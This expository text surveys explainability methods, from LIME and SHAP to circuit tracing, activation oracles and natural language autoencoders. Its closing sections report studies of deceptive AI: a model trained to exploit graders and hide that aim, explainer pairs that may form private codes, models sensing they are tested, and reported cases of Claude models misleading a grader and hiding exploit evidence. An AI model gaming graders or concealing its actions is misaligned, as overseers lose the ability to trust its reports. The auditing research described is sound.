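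For the Shapley values, take the borrower with a = 0 and b = 0 as the baseline. There are two orders:

- If a comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.8, and b then raises it to 1.0. The changes are 0.6 and 0.2.
- If b comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.3, and a then raises it to 1.0. The changes are 0.1 for b and 0.7 for a.

The averages are 0.65 for a and 0.15 for b, the same as the slopes. They sum to 0.8, which is the prediction minus the baseline. Both methods split the 0.1 from the interaction equally between the two features.

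This agreement disappears with other weights. Under LIME's kernel, with D² again equal to the number of missing features, the slopes are 0.6 + 0.1p and 0.1 + 0.1p, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). A very wide kernel has p = 0.5 and gives the numbers above. A width of 1 gives 0.673 and 0.173, and a very narrow kernel approaches 0.7 and 0.2, which are the drops in output when each feature is removed on its own from this borrower's record. Those drops sum to 0.9, so they do not split the 0.8 between the two features.

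The agreement also disappears with more features, even if the weights stay equal. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that an equally weighted fit over all subsets gives the Banzhaf values. These average a feature's effect over subsets, while Shapley values average it over orders. The two averages are the same for two features but differ for three or more. For example, suppose f is 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. The equally weighted slopes are 1/4 each, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each because they must sum to 1.

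The difference matters more when the features are numbers. If the predictor is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to its weights, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer*. A feature's SHAP value, assuming independent features, is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a predictor adds 0.01 to a patient's risk for each year of age, and the average age is 40. LIME without binning would give a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old the same slope for age. SHAP would give age a value of zero for the 40-year-old and 0.2 for the 60-year-old. The zero means that the patient's age is average, not that age doesn't matter to the predictor.

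### Choosing which explanations to read

A person judging the whole predictor needs more than one local explanation but has time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues choose which ones to show with a procedure called submodular pick.

The procedure first runs LIME on n inputs and puts the sizes of the coefficients in a table W, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute coefficient of feature j in the explanation of input i. Each feature then gets an importance

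Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

and a set V of explanations gets a coverage score, the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ · 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V]

The aim is to find the B explanations that together have the highest coverage. No fast exact method is known, so the procedure starts with an empty set and keeps adding the explanation that raises coverage most until it has B of them. Because coverage has diminishing returns (it is "submodular"), this greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

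Here is a made-up example with four documents, in which every word in an explanation has a coefficient of 1:

| Document | Words in its explanation | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.56 | (already chosen) |
| 3 | Posting, Re | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | church | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or about 1.73. "Host" and "Re" have an importance of about 1.41 each, and "church" has 1. The procedure picks document 2 and then document 4, because documents 1 and 3 would add nothing new. In user studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, people chose the better of two classifiers more often after seeing explanations picked this way than after seeing explanations picked at random.

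The coverage score has weaknesses for finding faults. A word counts as covered after one appearance, even if it pushes towards the opposite class in other documents. A shortcut that affects only a few inputs has low importance, so a small selection may leave it out. The procedure also needs an explanation for every candidate input. On 2016 hardware, LIME took about ten minutes to explain the Inception network's prediction for one photograph, so 1,000 photographs would have taken about a week.

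### The neighbourhood and the baseline

LIME's user has to choose how far the copies range from the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, using artificial data with eight features. Three features divided the inputs into six regions, and a different set of three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region.

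LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions, and in several regions it missed the features that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the sampling distance to a tenth for an input in one of those regions, LIME found the three local features. The forest had apparently learned the local rule there, and the default neighbourhood had been too wide for LIME to detect it.

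A wide neighbourhood can also make a feature that matters appear to have no effect. In an example from *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), the class depends on only one variable, and is 1 in a middle band of its values and 0 on both sides. Near an edge of the band, narrow and wide kernels give clearly different attributions, because a narrow neighbourhood contains one step in the output, while a wide one also contains the opposite step at the other edge, which can offset the first. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can become zero at certain kernel widths.

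Nobody has found a generally accepted way to set the width. *Green LIME* (2025) says that it is difficult, if not impossible, to choose a reasonable one without knowing the shape of the predictor's decision surface, and people usually run LIME to learn that shape. Knab and colleagues list nearly fifty variants of LIME, several of which adjust the neighbourhood automatically. But it is hard to say which variant to use, because they found that about half had no public code and that many papers compared a new variant only with the original.

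KernelSHAP has no width to set, but its results depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the loan example is instead someone who has also missed a payment but has not changed jobs, the baseline output is 0.8, so the attributions must sum to 0.2. The missed payment gets zero, since both people have one, and the job change gets all 0.2. Neither these attributions nor the earlier 0.65 and 0.15 are wrong, but they come from different comparisons, and readers can't tell which comparison a chart shows unless it includes the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to report such choices along with the attributions.

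### Sampling noise

Both methods use random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently.

More copies do not always help. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained a photograph twice, using 16,384 copies each time, and the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trace the problem to the default width for images, 0.25. If a photograph has 20 superpixels and each stays in a copy with probability one half, a typical copy lacks ten and has a weight of exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that lacks only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The chance of drawing a copy with at most one missing is 21 in 2²⁰, so 16,384 draws usually produce none.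 The copies then have so little weight in the fit that its penalty on large coefficients pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

Tan, Tian and Li propose drawing the copies near the original from the start, which converges to the same explanation as LIME with fewer samples. The width still matters, because at 0.25 their formula keeps each superpixel with probability 0.9999999, so nearly every copy would be identical to the original.

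SHAP's explanations can also vary from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on four tabular datasets, filling in missing features from 100 randomly chosen background rows, a number often used in SHAP's documentation. For one loan application that a predictor confidently rejected, one run gave the top three reasons as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same prediction gave savings, checking account status and credit history. An applicant who wanted to know what to change could have received either list. Condensing the background rows into clusters made the runs more alike, but the results could then be far from those with the full background.

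The noise is not always this bad. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets. SHAP involves no randomness when there are few enough features for a program to evaluate every subset and the background rows are fixed.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared LIME and KernelSHAP on 120 people from a US census dataset and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. Some of this difference may reflect the number of inputs, because LIME used 5,000 copies per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets with 40 background rows each, or up to 60,000 inputs. Patel also measured how much each explanation changed when only the random seed changed, and used this as the threshold for treating any other change as real. Anyone who relies on these methods can do the same by running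 the explainer a few times with different seeds.

A stable explanation may still be wrong about the predictor. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people with high scores. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy and thought COMPAS probably uses demographic features. But LIME was explaining the forest, where race may again be a proxy for missing features, and repeating the run cannot reveal this.

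### Unrealistic inputs and correlated features

The perturbed copies are often unlike anything in the real data. A photograph may have grey patches, for example, and KernelSHAP can produce a 19-year-old retiree by combining the age from one record with the employment status from another. Training does little to constrain a predictor's outputs on such inputs, so these outputs may be arbitrary, yet they affect the attributions. Patel notes that someone can also design a biased model so that LIME and SHAP make it look harmless.

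When features are correlated, SHAP values depend on how the method fills in the features it treats as missing. The interventional version draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws only from cases that match the known features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the two versions coincide if the features are independent.

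An extreme case shows the difference. Suppose a town has two districts of equal size and two ethnic groups, and each group lives entirely in its own district. A predictor outputs 1 for the first district and 0 for the second, and never uses ethnicity. The average output is 0.5, so for someone in the first district the attributions must sum to 0.5:

| Version | District | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
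| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the conditional version, ethnicity gets half the credit because knowing a person's ethnicity is enough to know the output. The interventional version changes ethnicity but keeps the district fixed, which creates residents who don't exist, and the output doesn't change.

The interventional version is therefore suited to checking whether a predictor uses race, and the conditional version to checking whether scores differ between groups. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but suggest assuming that features are independent to make it easier to compute, which leads to the interventional one. A reported "SHAP value" could therefore be either version.

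*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the interventional version can mislead when correlations are strong. In the same study, analysts rated a third version as the clearest, although it draws every missing feature separately and so produces even more impossible combinations. Readers' sense of an explanation's clarity is therefore a poor guide to whether its inputs were realistic. LIME has the same problem because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, its usual sampling also ignores the relations between features.

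### What the representation leaves out

An explanation can only include the parts its author defined at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a predictor that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching superpixels on and off cannot show that the predictor relies on the sepia tone, because the tone is not confined to any one superpixel.

Patel's experiment shows a less obvious effect of the representation. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to an unchanged random forest. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but for between 45% and 94%, depending on the ranges, SHAP's attribution for age changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with this rounding step is the same as explaining the original forest for a person of the rounded age,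 against a background of rounded ages. SHAP was therefore working properly but explaining a slightly different input, which a reader who saw only the word "age" would not know. The order of the features hardly changed, so the rounding would have mattered little to someone who only wanted the most important ones.

Additive explanations also have trouble with interactions between features. Suppose a fraud detector uses only two features, whether each of a customer's two addresses is foreign, and outputs 1 if exactly one is. For a customer with two foreign addresses, the output is 0, and two additive methods give neither feature any credit. A linear fit that weights all four combinations equally gives both features a slope of zero. The Shapley values against a customer with two domestic addresses are also zero, because switching an address to foreign raises the output by 1 if it is switched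 first and lowers it by 1 if it is switched second.

The linear fit predicts 0.5 for every input and explains none of the variation in the outputs, which at least shows that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the local model fits the perturbed copies and showing the user the result. SHAP's sum can't provide the same check, because the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline however badly they describe the combinations in between.

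Another option is to use a rule instead of a linear model. Anchors, a later method from the team behind LIME, returns conditions under which the prediction stays the same in most nearby cases. For a film review, it might report that "not" and "bad" together lead to a positive label, which separate scores for the two words could not express.

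## Neural networks and language models that explain other networks

LIME, SHAP and Anchors work from a predictor's inputs and outputs. Anyone with a neural network's weights can also record the numbers the network computes in between, which should reveal more about how it reaches its answers. These numbers are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and none is labeled.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to the numbers in it. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token separately. The numbers computed at any point in the model are called activations. Researchers have trained other networks to label these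 activations, to trace how they affect one another, and to translate them into English.

### Automated descriptions of neurons and features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. The news site The Decoder summarises the method in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
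2. GPT-4 then works from the description and simulates how strongly such a neuron would fire on each token of a text.
3. A program compares the simulated activations with the real ones, and the match is the description's score.

A common form of the score is the one that Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use. Write a(x, t) for the real activation on token t of text x, and â(x, t, E) for the activation simulated from description E. Then

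score(E) = average over texts x of corrₜ( a(x, t), â(x, t, E) )

where corrₜ is the correlation across the tokens of one text. Here is a made-up neuron with two candidate descriptions:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "city names" | Simulated from "the first city in a sentence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 6 | 10 | 0 |
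| run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| daily | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the real activations | | 0.99 | 0.76 |

"City names" scores highest, but "capital cities" would also score 0.99, because Paris and Rome are both capitals. Only a text that mentions a non-capital city, such as Milan or Lyon, could distinguish the two explanations. The score is a kind of fidelity, measured against the neuron instead of the predictor, and it has the same weakness.

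OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions, and when the explainer was more capable, but humans still outperformed GPT-4. The technique worked worse on larger networks.

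A high score also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the neuron. A neuron that fires on full stops could make later layers capitalise the next word, or it could help them count sentences. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts its GPT-4 description covered and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the described concepts to the rest of the network. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and their neurons played little to no causal role in the network's use of the described concepts.

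Part of the problem lies in the choice of neurons as the thing to describe. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for better units by rewriting an activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

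h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training penalises the autoencoder for using many vectors at once, so nearly all the strengths aᵢ are zero on any given token. Each vector dᵢ is called a feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features have no names after training, so somebody has to label them.

Running the explain-and-simulate procedure on millions of features takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues instead trained a language model to write a description directly from a feature's vector, without any example texts. The predictor was Llama-3.1-8B, and the training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labelled features. Another language model compared the descriptions of 1,550 features held back from training with their public labels, and scored them 76 out of 100 on average. Copying the label of the most similar training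 feature scored 58.5. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes the same approach and adds an adapter so that one explainer can also describe features from other language models.

When Li and colleagues scored the descriptions by simulation, the new ones had an average correlation of 0.45 and the public labels 0.43. A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in a feature's activation unexplained, so a label like "city names" is only a rough guide to when the feature fires.

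### Replacement models

A labelled list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built what they call a replacement model by substituting features for part of a language model, then followed the computation through those features. Unlike a global surrogate, a replacement model has to reproduce what each layer does on the way to the output.

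The researchers kept the attention heads and replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature of the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write xˡ for the residual stream at layer l and yˡ for the MLP's true output there. The feature activations aˡ and the reconstructed output ŷˡ are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · xˡ)

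ŷˡ = W_dec(1→l) · a¹ + … + W_dec(l→l) · aˡ

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training minimises

L = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢˡ)

Here wᵢ stands for all the output weights of feature i, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The first sum measures how badly the transcoder reproduces the MLPs. The second penalizes active features, and because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million and 235.

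When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, an explanation of the replacement model's prediction would often explain a different token from the one the original predicted.

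To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. According to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the full replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions unchanged, while the local one corrects each of them by its reconstruction error. For example, if one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features add up to 4.4, the local model adds a constant 0.6. It also fixes each attention head's pattern (how much the head draws on each earlier token) at the values from the original run. These changes force the output to equal the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

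With the attention patterns and corrections fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum over earlier features. Feature s contributes

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

to feature t, where w is the weight of the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. In the graph for one prompt, about 61% of the influence on the output went back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%.

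For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel routes. Some features track the approximate size of the answer. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promote answers that end in 5. The researchers also checked their feature labels by running every sum of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from example texts. For instance, they had mislabeled a "6 plus 9" feature as representing sums ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for less orderly subjects, such as different kinds of refusal.

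#### Testing the graph against the original network

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original network. Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs by switching off features in that network. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader test, they made the same change to the original network and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

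The transcoder may also reach the same result as the original network through different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version collapsed this repeated interaction into a single step. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original network if the features there do reinforce each other.

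Some of the computation is missing from the graphs. Since the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot explain why a head attended to a particular word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features that fire on text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked 1945 over the other two years. In another case, the model refused a request for malware in which some words were scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may invent an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

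In May 2025 Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs for open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses the problem of attention with a method called ACC++, which looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a given pair of tokens. ACC++ needs only one run of the original model and no replacement model.

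### Language models that read activations

Studying an attribution graph takes a long time, even after software has removed the less influential nodes. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) offers a quicker method. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, such as whether the text being processed was positive, and answers in ordinary language.

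The oracle starts as a copy of the predictor. Its prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each recorded activation. At placeholder i, after the oracle's second layer, a program adds the recorded activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The scaling gives both vectors the same length, so the oracle can take activations from any layer. It trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions that set an assistant's role, and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations it received. These prediction examples need no human labels, and any collection of text can supply more. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only 10 hours on one GPU.

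#### Finding what the text does not contain

An oracle might reconstruct the predictor's text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes ordinary accuracy scores hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used predictors with knowledge that could not be read from the prompt. In one test, they used 20 models that had been trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo.

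| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4%, best earlier method that used internals |
| An instruction that the prompt contained only in encoded form | 59% | 52%, best earlier method that used internals |
| Facts about invented people, from activations on their names | about 14% | about 5%, the same model without oracle training |

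The oracle never trained on activations from these specially prepared models, so the results show some ability to read information beyond the text, although the scores are low. In the last test, the predictors answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions. Their activations on a name alone may therefore have contained little information for the oracle to find.

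Simpler methods can also do about as well as the oracle. On these two secret-keeping tasks and a third, in which the predictor concealed the user's gender, the best method without access to the predictor's internals was to have the predictor continue a message that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks.

#### Wrong and empty answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often guesses wrong. It is not trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer with or without good grounds. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented details and answers too vague to be proved wrong. They traced part of the problem to the training questions, many of which required details that are hard to recover from activations and so encouraged guessing.

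To get better questions, Bauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a predictor's written reasoning and had it split each text in two. It then wrote a question about the later part that might be answerable from the activations of the earlier part, but not from the earlier part's words alone. This was the most useful of several changes, which together raised the chance-adjusted score on AObench, their own benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for avoiding unsupported details rose to 85%, but they still say that oracles hallucinate frequently.

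They also found that some earlier tests had been too harsh. An oracle that had to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when sycophancy was present, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83.

Asking the same question several times helps a user filter out made-up answers. On the Taboo task, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of the cases remained, so the filter also removed roughly three fifths of the right answers.

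### Natural language autoencoders

Training on questions requires known answers, and nobody has a full list of what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid needing such answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is calculated like a surrogate's R² but on activations instead of outputs. If a description omits something that matters to the activation, the reconstruction is less accurate, so training pushes the verbaliser to include it.

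The two models first train on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context contained clues.

#### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

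The training objective does not require a description to be true. A verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which a false sentence reliably stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently did this in an artificial setting where the right descriptions were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

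Yet a description can pick out the right activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev built independently, whose descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers still sorted the same activations into categories better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, and it is fair to read FVE with the same caution.

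The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an autoencoder generated the claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not name. Such errors are easy to believe because they fit the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims.

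All these checks concern statements about the text, which a person can verify by reading it. A statement that the model suspects a trap can't be verified this way, and its reliability may differ.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false statements by rewarding claims that a language model could verify and penalising those it could refute. They added this reward only for a short period at the end of training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes unsupported additions from the loss of details from the source. Penalising only additions encourages the loss of details, since a description that claims little is seldom false.

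#### Latent knowledge

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions contain information missing from the predictor's own answers. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Apparently it had extracted information from the text that it could not report directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was given only the text and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. An evaluator who wants facts about the text would do well to try a stronger model before looking at activations, which are more useful for facts about the predictor.

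To find knowledge that training has added to a predictor, it helps to remove what the original model already had. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and had an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

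### Whether a model explains itself best

The oracles and autoencoders described so far mostly start as copies of the predictor. Li and colleagues tested whether this is an advantage. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The predictor stays fixed while a copy of it is trained as the explainer, so the copy is explaining its own earlier state.

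The explainer has three tasks. In the first, it describes what makes a feature fire. In the second, it predicts how the predictor's output would change if an activation from a different sentence replaced one of the predictor's own, such as the activation for "Rome" in place of "Paris". In the third, it is given a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicts how the predictor's answer would change without the hint.

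| Task | Predictor | Copy of the predictor | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe held-out features (similarity to labels) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Describe whole activations (simulation score × 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 21.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predict the effect of replacing an activation (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

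Copies did better in every comparison in the table, but for descriptions the advantage may come mainly from having similar activations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the predictor, described the held-out features as well as the copy did, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the predictor's activations into its own, but 74.1 with a conversion trained beforehand. On whole activations, the conversion trained beforehand raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the copy's.

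Removing a hint gives clearer evidence of an advantage, because the explainer works from the text and receives no activations to convert. A copy of Qwen3-8B can presumably draw on whatever makes Qwen3-8B choose its answers, but it needs training to do so. Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% of these cases exactly right and predicted a change in only 8.6%.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, by contrast, a small decoder built on Qwen3-4B, which reconstructs text from activations, outperformed verbalisers that matched the larger models whose activations they read. The methods differed as well as the models, so this does not refute Li and colleagues, but it shows that a better method can outweigh the benefit of a matching explainer. An evaluator who suspects that a predictor is deceptive may also be safer with a different explainer, since a copy could share the predictor's faults.

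### Audits for hidden objectives

A predictor could behave well in every test because it has learned what testers look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a controlled version of this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, including exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

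Three of the teams found it. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, and it failed. The comparison shows that access helped, but not how much looking inside the model contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

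Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same model using automated agents instead of human teams. Agents that could read the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with the comparison tools. The agents with descriptions could also find it without the training data that had produced the objective, which agents in earlier work could not. This is better evidence that internal access itself helps, although the model still had only a single planted fault. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests, since commercial training changes a model in many ways at once.

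Bazzani and Mossing designed tests closer to ordinary audit questions. In one, Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, an auditor would want to know whether the square caused the mistake. The researchers determined this by asking the question again without the misleading square, and then checked whether a judge could tell from the autoencoder's description alone.

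Scores on this test improved during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' improvements to the autoencoder raised them. The researchers suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They also cite a study in which using activation readers was no better than using the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. If this holds more widely, an auditor who wants to know the effect of a hint should, where possible, remove the hint and run the model again.

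The descriptions were more useful for catching fabrications. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations in the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

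### Internal evidence in pre-release tests

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in reports called system cards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In several cases the internal evidence changed what a test result seemed to mean.

One test places the model in a simulated company, where it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would act in a situation it took to be real.

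To check such readings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. This rule is sensitive to errors. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. But only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in ordinary use and fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, though nobody can confirm what the model represented in any single transcript.

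The audit of Mythos Preview found a different problem in a training task that required a script without macros. The model used a macro anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. From the script alone, this could be a careless error, but the descriptions of the model's activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report two similar cases from Anthropic's audits. An early version of Mythos Preview removed the evidence of a security exploit it had devised, and the descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader during training, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

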